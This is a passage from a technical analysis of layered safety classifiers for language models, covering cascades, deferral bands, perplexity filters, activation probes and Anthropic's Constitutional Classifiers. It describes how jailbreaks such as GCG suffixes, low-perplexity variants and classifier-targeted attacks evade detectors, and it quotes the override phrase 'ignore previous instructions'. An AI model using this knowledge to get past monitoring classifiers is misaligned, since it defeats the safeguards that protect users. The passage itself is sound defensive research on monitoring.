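These formulas need calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the items scored 0.2 should be harmful. Classifiers are often miscalibrated because harm is much rarer in use than in training. If half of the training examples were harmful, a score of 0.9 can be well calibrated for that mix, but the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.09% when one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. Developers can correct for this if they know the prevalence, or avoid the problem by choosing a threshold directly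 from error rates on real traffic.

### Overconfident screens and deferral bands

Miscalibration does more damage to a deferral band. A band saves money by sending only items with middling scores to the second stage, so it relies on the screen's mistakes having middling scores. Mistakes with very high or very low scores fall outside the band, and the second stage can't correct them.

Guard models, which are language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, tend to be overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found that several made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. On prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8%, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 34.9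 percentage points. Models released since then may behave differently.

Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped, especially for classifying responses. It divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which spreads out scores that had bunched near 0 and 1. But it doesn't change the order of the items, so a developer could get the same result by moving the edges of the band of scores sent to the second stage. If the first stage ranks a harmful item below most harmless ones, no band of reasonable width will include it.

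*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in GuardChain, a system that passes prompts through a filter for fixed text patterns, a lightweight classifier based on word and character counts, and then a small neural network. The second stage escalates prompts that score between 0.35 and 0.65. On attacks from sources absent from the training data, the first two stages together missed 2,307 of 3,196, or 72%, and escalation recovered only 397 of those. The paper describes all 2,307 as scored too confidently to escalate, which cannot be right if the third stage caught 397, but most of them evidently did score outside the escalation range.

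Widening the band from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of 0.5 raised the cascade's F1 from 0.478 to 0.573. The neural network alone scored 0.981, but 97% of the test prompts were attacks, so flagging every prompt would have scored 0.985. The neural network's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 7 for the cascade. The screen's confident mistakes limited the cascade's recall, but the test doesn't show how much better the neural network would have done at the same false positive rate.

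Majhi and colleagues also show that the band has to be centred on the threshold the classifier uses. For toxic comments, the best threshold was 0.15. A margin of 0.15 around it would escalate every comment scoring from 0 to 0.30, including most harmless ones. They recommend a margin of 0.05 instead, so that only borderline comments go to the next stage.

### What a gate gives up

A gate discards the screen's score once it has escalated an item. In the earlier example, a gate that escalated 20% of harmless traffic had 58.2% recall at a 0.1% FPR. A deferral band could also flag items outright when the screen's score is extremely high, which would catch some harmful items that the second stage would have cleared. But some of those flags are false alarms, so the second stage needs a stricter threshold to keep the same overall FPR. If the developer reserves a tenth of the permitted false alarms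 for outright flags, recall rises only to 58.6%. If the developer reserves a fifth, recall is slightly lower than with the plain gate.

An upper threshold is more useful when harm is common. In the simulation by Thomas and colleagues, the model could flag 82.5% of violent extremism without human review at a precision of 95%, but half of the comments in the simulation were violations. With the same error rates, precision would be about 68% if 10% of comments were violations, and about 0.2% if one in 10,000 were. Google DeepMind's system for Gemini also uses two thresholds, which its developers choose by minimising a weighted sum of errors.

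Keeping the first score for the final decision helps much more in this example. If the system still escalates 20% of harmless traffic but flags escalated items by a weighted sum of both scores, recall rises from 58% to about 67%. Anthropic uses the same form when it averages the two scores on escalated exchanges. A full score ensemble, which runs both detectors on everything, reaches about 70% but requires 101 units per item instead of 21. Most of the gate's lost recall here therefore comes from ignoring the screen's score in the final decision, and relatively little from the harmful items that the screen drops. With a weaker screen or a smaller budget, the dropped items would matter more.

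An ensemble also adds false alarms when it flags items that the second stage alone would have correctly cleared. In the calculation above, a stricter final threshold offsets those extra false alarms. If a developer adds the first stage's score but leaves the threshold unchanged, recall may rise simply because the system flags more items.

### Flagging when any detector fires

The any-detector rule has the opposite problem to a gate, because every added detector brings its own false alarms. A harmless item gets through only if every detector passes it. If detector i has an FPR of fᵢ and the errors are independent, the probability of this is the product of all the (1 − fᵢ), so:

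system FPR = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

If a system flags an item whenever any detector does, and the detectors' false alarms are independent, five detectors with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% each give a system FPR of 4.9%, and twenty give 18%. If the false alarms are not independent, the system's FPR can be as low as the highest individual FPR, when the other detectors only repeat that detector's false alarms, or as high as the sum of all the FPRs, when no two detectors share any.

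To keep the system's FPR within α, each of n detectors therefore needs a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction gives each one an FPR of α/n, which keeps the system within α however the errors overlap. The Šidák correction allows each one 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), which is exact for independent errors. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) notes that the Šidák correction does not hold for every kind of dependence. The two corrections differ very little in practice. For ten detectors and a 1% system limit, Bonferroni allows 0.1% each and Šidák about 0.1005%.

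The stricter thresholds use up much of the benefit. Take two independent detectors with a separation of 2 and a system FPR of 1%:

| Rule | Recall at a 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| One detector | 37% |
| Flag if either fires, each at about a 0.5% FPR | 49% |
| Flag if both fire, each at a 10% FPR | 58% |
| Average of the two scores | 69% |

If the second detector duplicates the first, halving each one's permitted FPR lowers recall from 37% to 28%. The developer can avoid this by measuring the combined FPR on harmless traffic and loosening the thresholds until the combined FPR reaches the limit.

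The any-detector rule sometimes performs better than the bell-curve model predicts, because it works best when each detector catches a kind of harm that the other misses entirely. This can happen when an attack targets one classifier. Leong used an automated method that adds text to a harmful prompt until the target classifier scores it as safe. Llama Guard, which was not the target, flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that fooled the target. A gate that used the target as its screen would have missed all 49.

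GPT-4o-mini flagged 83.7% of a set of 49 attack prompts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. At that rate, a million ordinary exchanges could produce 7,000 false alarms. The protection weakens when the attacker knows about the second detector. In a test where the attacker had full access to two closely related classifiers, Leong found that both scored 11 of 20 attack prompts as safe.

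## Adding features to simple detectors: perplexity, text classifiers and probes

A developer can also strengthen a weak detector without adding a second one, by giving it another feature or by replacing it with a classifier that extracts more information from the same input. Neither change helps if the input doesn't contain the evidence.

### Perplexity and prompt length

In 2023 Zou and colleagues published an automated attack called GCG. It appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps adjusting the string until the model complies. The strings look like gibberish, and Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tried to detect them by measuring how improbable each prompt was to GPT-2, an older and fairly small language model. GPT-2 gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a prompt with t tokens is:

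perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the relevant ones were above 200.

Some harmless prompts scored even higher, up to ten times as high. Alon and Kamfonas collected about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources and found high perplexity especially in single words and short phrases that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. At a threshold of 400, which nearly all the GCG prompts exceeded, F2 (a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall) was 87.0%. This implies roughly 250 false alarms among about 26,000 harmless test prompts, an FPR of about 1%. Raising the threshold to 1,000 avoided many of these false alarms but missed more attacks, and F2 rose to 91.6%.

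The two researchers then trained a classifier on both perplexity and token count using LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. F2 rose to 99.1%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set, and an F2 that high is possible only with almost no false alarms.

Length helps because perplexity is an average over tokens, so the score doesn't show how many tokens there were. A prompt of two tokens with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 has a perplexity of 1,000. If 58 more tokens were added, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would fall to about 12. A short prompt can therefore reach 1,000 with one odd word, while a long one has to be improbable almost throughout. Ordinary long texts are rarely that improbable, but a request followed by a long string of gibberish can be. Length alone would be a poor detector, since plenty of harmless prompts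 are just as long, but the classifier can use it to interpret the perplexity score.

These scores all exclude a second group of attacks, jailbreaks that people wrote by hand to get around GPT-4's safeguards. The two-feature classifier missed all 23 in the test set. They were fluent, so their perplexity resembled that of ordinary text, and their length didn't help distinguish them. The evidence of harm was in the prompts' meaning, which neither perplexity nor length measures. A classifier that used the words themselves might still have detected it.

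Later work has mostly confirmed this limit. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreaks and got no detections in 3,000 records. The whole study used only 100 different prompts, so this is weaker evidence than 3,000 separate failures would be, but it is hard to explain except as a failure of the feature. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that perplexity worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces readable text. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

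Attackers can also make gibberish less conspicuous. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested an attack algorithm designed to keep perplexity low while searching for a working string. Its prompts almost always passed a filter on the whole prompt's perplexity, but only 20% passed a filter that measured perplexity in short windows. The windowed filter uses the same token probabilities but averages over fewer of them, so an improbable passage stands out more. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further and scores individual tokens. Neither method can detect an adversarial prompt that has no improbable passage.

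### Word counts and a small neural network

Classifiers that use the words themselves can catch some fluent jailbreaks, because many jailbreaks reuse phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". TF-IDF represents the words with little computation. It gives each word or short phrase a weight that rises with its frequency in the prompt and falls with its frequency across the training data. A classifier then learns which weights indicate an attack.

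Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on such weights in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*. The classifier blocked 96.5% of attacks in their test set, compared with 4.6% for ShieldGemma, Google's two-billion-parameter guard model. But it also blocked 13% of harmless prompts, while ShieldGemma blocked about 2%. The 13% figure is easy to overlook because the paper treats "harmless" as the positive class and so reports the 96.5% as specificity. ShieldGemma's task was also somewhat different, since it looks for harmful content and many jailbreaks contain only an attempt to override the model's instructions.

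GuardChain, the three-stage pipeline from Majhi and colleagues described earlier, also uses TF-IDF in the lightweight classifier between its pattern filter and its neural network (Mamba-130M). The most accurate version again uses LightGBM as this classifier. The prompts came from nine public collections. One test set was a random sample from all nine, a second disguised the text with digits for letters, altered characters and unusual Unicode symbols, and a third came from five collections that the lightweight classifier had not trained on. The table gives F1 and the average time per prompt, with LightGBM running on a CPU and the neural network on a GPU.

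| Test set | LightGBM alone | Neural network alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 0.968, 49 ms | 0.960, 24 ms | 0.911, 33 ms |
| Disguised text | 0.948, 66 ms | 0.927, 24 ms | 0.942, 39 ms |
| Unfamiliar sources | 0.412, 49 ms | 0.981, 24 ms | 0.573, 43 ms |

On familiar sources, the pipeline did worse than either classifier alone. The pattern filter seems to be responsible, since the filter and LightGBM without the neural network had an F1 of 0.909. The filter decided 18% of the prompts before they reached LightGBM. If it can only block a prompt or pass it on, and LightGBM performed as it did alone, the drop in F1 means the filter raised the FPR from 2.5% to at least 17%. Later stages could not reverse those blocks. The neural network raised F1 by only 0.002, because 1.9% of prompts reached it.

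Majhi and colleagues built the pipeline partly because a TF-IDF classifier and the neural network shared only 23% of their errors on familiar sources. They conclude that the two fail on different inputs, but independent errors would overlap much less. Given the two error rates, independent classifiers would share about 10 errors among the 5,924 prompts. These two shared about 90, if the 23% is a share of all the prompts that either classifier got wrong.

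The width of the deferral band made little difference in most domains. Widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of 0.5 changed F1 by at most 0.004 on familiar attacks, disguised attacks, hate speech and personal information. LightGBM scored few of these items near 0.5, so the wider band escalated few additional ones.

Toxic comments were an exception, with F1 rising from 0.773 to 0.797 and the average time from 59 to 75 milliseconds. Because of the low toxicity threshold, the wider band sent 99.5% of all comments to the neural network. The gain in F1 is hard to believe, because the neural network alone scored 0.301 on toxicity, and a pipeline that sends it nearly everything could hardly reach 0.797 on the same measure. The network scored low because its later training on jailbreaks had partly overwritten what it had learned about toxic language.

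Band width also mattered on attacks from unfamiliar sources, as described earlier, and the paper's appendices suggest why. In a later experiment, LightGBM's F1 rose from 0.412 to 0.991 on that same test set but fell from 0.948 to 0.346 on disguised text. Majhi and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the figures would fit a classifier trained on undisguised prompts from all nine collections, including the five held back in the main experiment. In the later experiment, widening the band from 0.05 to 0.35 raised F1 on disguised text from 0.346 to 0.645 and escalated 34% of prompts. So the finding that width hardly matters probably applies only when the first stage has trained on text similar to what it screens.

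This would also change how to interpret the neural network's score of 0.981 on unfamiliar sources. The researchers used one trained copy of the network for all three test sets, and that copy may also have trained on the mixed collections. Another neural model in the paper, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma, scored 0.795 when trained without the five held-back collections and 0.997 when trained on data from all nine. The network's advantage over word counts may therefore come partly from extracting more from the prompt and partly from better training examples, neither of which gives the pipeline any information beyond the prompt.

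Adding more features of the same kind helped in some domains but not in others. With a simple TF-IDF classifier, F1 on familiar attacks rose from 0.784 with the ten most useful words and phrases to 0.962 with 20,000. For toxicity, F1 was 0.508 with 100 and 0.510 with 20,000. The paper attributes the toxicity result to a ceiling in the dataset. Any such ceiling must be higher than 0.51, because a different TF-IDF classifier reached 0.603 on the same dataset and a fine-tuned language model reached 0.600. The similar scores of these two very different classifiers do suggest that disputed labels are part of the problem.

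Majhi and colleagues also tested a method similar to the perplexity-and-length approach. They trained a small router to decide which prompts to escalate, using LightGBM's score and five simple text properties such as length, average word length and repetition. On familiar sources, the router achieved an F1 of 0.980, compared with 0.971 for a fixed band, and escalated only 1.1% of prompts. On disguised text, its F1 fell to 0.314, worse than the fixed band (0.387) and worse than never escalating (0.346). The router had learned from undisguised prompts when LightGBM's score was reliable, but on disguised prompts LightGBM gave wrong answers with high confidence.

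### Higher-order terms in a probe

A linear probe multiplies each of the monitored model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one activation indicates that a prompt mentions a dangerous chemical and another that it asks for instructions. The probe can add the two contributions, but to give extra weight to their appearing together, it needs another term, such as the product of the two activations.

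Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such products one degree at a time, in what they call a truncated polynomial classifier. If z is the list of activations, averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, the score up to degree n is:

score = w₀ + z·w₁ + Σₖ₌₂ⁿ Σᵣ₌₁ᴿ λₖᵣ (z·uₖᵣ)ᵏ

The first two terms are the ordinary linear probe. For each higher degree k, the classifier measures how strongly the activations point in each of R learned directions (the uₖᵣ), raises each result to the power k, and sums them with weights λₖᵣ. Squaring a weighted sum produces the products of all pairs of activations, so the classifier doesn't need a separate weight for every pair. With R = 64, each extra degree has 64 times as many weights as the linear probe, but all five degrees together are only about 0.005% of the size of the largest models tested.

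The linear probe is trained first and its weights are frozen. Each higher degree is then trained to improve the score from the degrees below it, so stopping after the first degree gives exactly the original probe. When classifying a prompt, the classifier converts the running score to a probability after each degree and stops once the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. This works like a deferral band, except that each later stage adds to the earlier score instead of replacing it. For Google's Gemma 3, the early-stopping version often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

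Oldfield and colleagues trained the classifiers on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks. The table gives F1, in percent, for four monitored models. The validation prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, and the 1,725 test prompts were a separate set.

| Monitored model | Linear probe, test | Polynomial, test | Gain on test | Gain on validation |
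|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 | 1.85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 | 2.08 |

One point of F1 on this test set probably corresponds to about 15 prompts, so even the larger gains are modest. For Qwen3, the polynomial probe improved clearly on validation prompts but hardly at all on test prompts, which suggests that the extra terms mostly learned patterns specific to the training pool. The linear probes scored about 10 to 12 points lower on the test set than on validation, a drop several times larger than any gain from higher degrees.

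Most of the polynomial probe's benefit may come from pairwise products. A simpler probe that used only these scored 88.79 on Gemma 3, almost the same as the polynomial, and 84.78 on Llama 3.2, slightly better than the polynomial. On gpt-oss-20b, the polynomial was ahead by 0.92 points. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that performance often did not rise steadily as they added degrees. But they report that for particular categories of harm, the polynomial was up to 10% more accurate than the linear probe on some models.

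The polynomial gets the same input as the linear probe, the averaged activations, so it cannot recover what the averaging removed, such as a few harmful lines in a very long prompt. The researchers suggest adding a final stage in which a separate language model reads the prompt itself, as in Anthropic's combination of a probe with an external classifier.

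## Anthropic's probe screens and two-stage Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested layered detectors in two studies. The first, from 2025, compared possible screens on a fixed set of prompts. The second, *Constitutional Classifiers++* from January 2026, compared four complete systems and tested them against paid attackers. The computational savings in both studies are fairly easy to check, but it is harder to tell how much more harmful content the added layers caught.

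### Cheap monitors on a fixed test set

In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues tried to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They trained their detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half harmful and half harmless, which Claude models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The detectors read only the prompt, not the response. The monitored model reads the same prompt, so a detector can reuse activations the model has already computed. Prompts also contain the vast majority of the tokens a service processes.

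The simplest probe averages the activations over all the tokens and computes one score. A short harmful passage can disappear in that average, as it did in Google DeepMind's tests on long code prompts. The researchers therefore also tried a moving average. A probe trained in the same way gives each token a score sₜ between 0 and 1, and the detector updates a running average mₜ that gives half its weight to the newest token:

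mₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × mₜ₋₁

The prompt's final score is the highest value the running average reaches. If three tokens in a row score 0.9 and all the others score 0, the running average peaks at about 0.79, however long the prompt is. A plain average of the same scores over 1,000 tokens would be below 0.003.

The researchers also tried a probe that reads the activations after an added question about whether the prompt is harmful, and a classifier made by retraining only the monitored model's last layer. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers from smaller language models. They measured performance with a variant of the AUC that covers only low false positive rates. Several of the compute figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the size of its models confidential.

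| Detector | Cost, as a share of the monitored model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The averaging probe and the moving-average probe have the same training and use the same activations. They differ only in how they combine the tokens, so the activations contained evidence that the averaging probe detected poorly. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one gave no clear further improvement.

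Cunningham and colleagues then used each detector as the screen in a gated cascade, always with their best classifier, a fine-tuned version of the largest model, as the second stage. With either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the screen, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, without a significant loss in performance.

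The second stage uses about as much compute as the monitored model, while the probe uses almost none. By the formula given earlier, a cascade can run on a tenth of the second stage's compute if it escalates just under 10% of harmless prompts with the probe as its screen, or only about 6% with the retrained layer. If the whole system must use less than 5%, the retrained layer takes up most of that limit and leaves room to escalate less than 1% of prompts, while the probe leaves room for almost 5%. This explains why the probe was the best screen at very low compute limits, although the retrained layer was the better detector. The harmless test prompts included many borderline ones, so the cascades would probably escalate less, and therefore use less compute, on ordinary traffic.

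### How a cascade can beat its second stage or lose to its first

Some of the cascades performed slightly better than the large classifier alone, even though they didn't use the screen's score after escalating a prompt. The earlier table of threshold pairs shows the same effect: the second stage caught 46% of harmful items alone but 58% behind a screen that escalated 20% of harmless traffic. The screen removed false alarms, so the second stage could use a looser threshold at the same FPR.

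The gain depends on the screen clearing harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this happens because the two make uncorrelated errors.

They also found that a cascade with a high first threshold could do worse than its first stage alone. In the same table, one screen escalates 1% of harmless prompts and 37% of harmful ones. At an overall FPR of 0.1%, the cascade catches about 36% of harmful prompts, while the screen alone would catch 14%. At an FPR of 5%, the screen alone would catch 64% with a lower threshold, but the cascade could catch no more than the 37% that reach its second stage.

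The study's performance measure covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, so this shortfall worsens the cascade's score. A service that would never accept refusing 5% of harmless prompts has less reason to care about that part of the comparison, but the 37% limit would still be a serious problem for it.

About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from people who had attacked other classifiers on other models and knew nothing about these detectors. The researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is working on. In a gated cascade, an attacker may need to defeat only the weaker screen, so better average performance on fixed prompts does not guarantee better protection.

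### One classifier for the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* builds on a system that Anthropic introduced in 2025, in which one classifier screened the prompt and another screened the response. Both were trained on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased compute costs by 23.7%.

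Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and response classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first and then reads the response in small batches as the model generates it, always together with the prompt. The researchers found that their existing prompt classifier could do this without special training. The change increased the classifiers' compute use by 50%, because the old response classifier was a smaller model.

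This gives a classifier evidence that the old response classifier did not have. The paper's later steps change how the system reads the exchange or how much compute it uses, but they add no further evidence.

To compare the systems, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that work across many questions. Participants had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, which counted as harmful if it earned at least half the score of an answer from an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first-generation system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, or about half as many per query.

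### What the plain cascade saved

The researchers then put another classifier in front of the exchange classifier. This first stage was an internal model that costs about a third as much to run as the second stage, which they fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks that Anthropic's own testers had written, and it escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

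They report that the first stage accounts for about 77% of the system's cost. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage's share is 0.333/0.433, or 77%, so the figures agree. Halving the escalation rate would cut total compute by only about 12%, while a screen that used much less compute could cut the total by most of the 77%.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier, but the updated second-stage classifier alone accounts for a factor of three. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade. The formula would predict about 2.3 from the cascade alone, and the difference may partly reflect rounding in the published figures. By either figure, the updated classifier seems to have saved more compute than the extra layer did.

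Participants found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. The two systems also refused similar shares of production traffic, 0.036% and 0.038%. A cascade of this kind isn't designed to catch more, because the researchers chose the second classifier's threshold as if it worked alone, so the gate could only remove flags. On these results, the added layer saved money while keeping detection roughly constant.

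### Training a probe on responses as they appear

Most of the cascade's computation went to its screen, so the researchers next tried a linear probe. It scores each token using activations from every layer of the guarded model. They estimate that even a small separate language model takes about 20,000 times as much computation per token as such a probe.

A probe that monitors a response as it appears must judge it before it is complete, but the training labels describe the whole exchange. Two responses might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one becomes harmful. Ordinary training penalises the probe for scoring that paragraph low in the harmful exchange and high in the harmless one, so the probe would learn to give a harmless paragraph a middling score.

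Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They smooth the scores by averaging them over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot flag a response. They also weight each position's contribution to the training penalty by how high its smoothed score z̄ₜ is:

penalty = Σₜ wₜ × ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

Here y is the label of the whole exchange, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. A score of 0 means a probability of one half.

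Suppose the smoothed score is −4 at nine positions and 2 at a tenth. The tenth position has about 98% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore receives almost no penalty for scoring the other nine positions as harmless, but in a harmless exchange it receives nearly the full penalty for the one high score. This is similar to how the detector is used, since a single high score can block the rest of a response.

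The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to jailbreak Anthropic's models. Either change alone reduced the number of attacks that got through, and the two together worked best. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from all layers, and more succeeded when it used fewer layers. Smoothing over only a few tokens or over many more than 16 made detection worse. Too much smoothing presumably has the same drawback as averaging over a whole prompt.

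The finished probe beat the smaller of the cascade's two classifiers and almost matched the one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. All three had thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers. A comparison at the same false positive rate on general conversations can therefore overstate how well the probe would work for a service with many scientists among its users.

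### Why the probe added more than another classifier

The researchers then combined pairs of detectors by taking a weighted average of their scores. Averaging the small and extra-small external classifiers gave a modest improvement over either alone. Averaging the small classifier with the probe gave a much larger improvement and used less compute.

To explain this, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the same jailbreak attempts, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two detectors put the attempts in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two external classifiers, so the probe could more often give a high score to an attempt that the small classifier had scored too low.

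The lower correlation is probably only part of the reason. The probe was also a better detector than the extra-small classifier, so adding it would have helped more even if the correlation had been the same. The separation formula from earlier shows how the two advantages combine. In this table, the first detector has a separation of 3 and catches 46% of harmful items at a 0.1% FPR. The other numbers are made up for illustration.

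| Second detector's separation | Recall of the pair at correlation 0.8 | Recall of the pair at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 47% | 55% |
| 2.9 | 51% | 62% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the weaker second detector adds almost nothing. A stronger detector with the same correlation adds a few percentage points, as does an equally weak one with a lower correlation. The detector that is both stronger and less correlated adds far more. Anthropic's comparison changed both properties at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

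The rank correlations also cover only jailbreak attempts. The formula needs the correlation on harmless exchanges as well, because that determines how many false alarms remain after averaging. If the probe and the classifier react to the same scientific vocabulary, their false alarms could overlap more than their misses do.

The probe may differ so much from the external classifiers because it reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while they are separate language models that process the text themselves. This could explain the difference even though the probe and the classifiers were trained on similar data and the probe's labels came from another Constitutional Classifier. In Kotte's experiments on labelling words, a probe on the same network helped less than a separately trained second model, which fits this explanation. Having two different networks may therefore matter more than whether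 one of the detectors is a probe.

Anthropic describes the two as complementary and says attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. The 2025 study had left open whether probes would be easier to defeat when attacked directly. The correlations do not settle that question, because the attacks in the test set were not aimed at this probe.

The comparison between pairs is the paper's best evidence that an extra detector caught more harmful content, because the researchers tested the detectors on the same attacks and held the false positive rate on WildChat constant. They chose the weights on the test set, which normally makes results look too good. The bias is probably small here, because they tuned only one number per pair and equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier. The researchers also counted an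 attack as blocked if the detector flagged any point in the response, even if harmful text came earlier. They acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeeded.

They also tested the pair as a cascade, in which the probe decides which exchanges the external classifier reads. On the same attacks, the cascade caught more than the small classifier did alone and used about one hundredth of the compute. Since the external classifier uses nearly all the compute, this saving implies that it read only about 1% of exchanges. The pair can therefore improve detection without both scoring every exchange, provided that the probe scores most attacks high enough to escalate them.

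### The production system

The final system uses this arrangement to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an external classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 and the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 given earlier. Anthropic ran it on production traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, recording the system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it.

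The table compares the four systems. Compute is relative to the researchers' own version of the first generation.

| System | Guarded model | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% | 8.8 |
| Plain cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
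| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

A simple calculation reproduces the reduction in compute from the last step. The plain cascade used 0.433 units of compute per exchange. If the probe uses no compute and the new system escalates 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses 1 unit, the average is 0.055 units. That is about 7.9 times less, close to the factor of roughly eight that the researchers report. Most of the reduction comes from replacing the compute-heavy screen, and the rest comes from the lower escalation rate.

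The production system used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Another version of the abstract, on the ICLR website, gives a 5.4-fold reduction because Cunningham and colleagues present the plain cascade as the production system there. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would presumably be higher for a model that needs less compute, since the same classifier would make up more of the total.

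The size of the drop in refusals depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the original system's published refusal rate of 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the researchers' own version of that system, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. The production system also refused almost 40% more traffic than the plain cascade, so some of its advantage in catching attacks could come from a lower effective threshold. The traffic and the guarded models also differed, so the refusal rates alone are not enough to estimate that effect.

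### How certain the vulnerability rates are

The table suggests that each system was at least as robust as the one before it, but the rates are based on very few discoveries. If people find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate per query, the number they find follows a Poisson distribution, so we can use each count to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | 95% interval, per million queries |
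|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 to 32 |
| Plain cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 3 to 21 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four intervals overlap, but the rates could still differ, so a direct comparison is more informative. Participants found 14 vulnerabilities in the first-generation and production systems together, and 22% of the queries to those two systems went to the production system. If both were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that the production system accounted for at most one of the 14, so its lower rate could easily be luck.

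The evidence is somewhat stronger if we group the three systems that read whole exchanges. Participants found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to those systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the first generation. If the true rates were equal, the newer systems would do at least this well about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence that reading the prompt and response together helps, but it doesn't show that the later layers helped.

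The evidence that the exchange classifier and the plain cascade are about equally hard to break is also imprecise. With 2 and 5 discoveries, a 95% interval for the ratio of their rates runs from about one sixth to ten, so the cascade could be several times easier or harder to break. The claim that the cascade saved money without weakening detection therefore rests partly on its design, particularly a first threshold that passes nearly all known attacks to the second stage.

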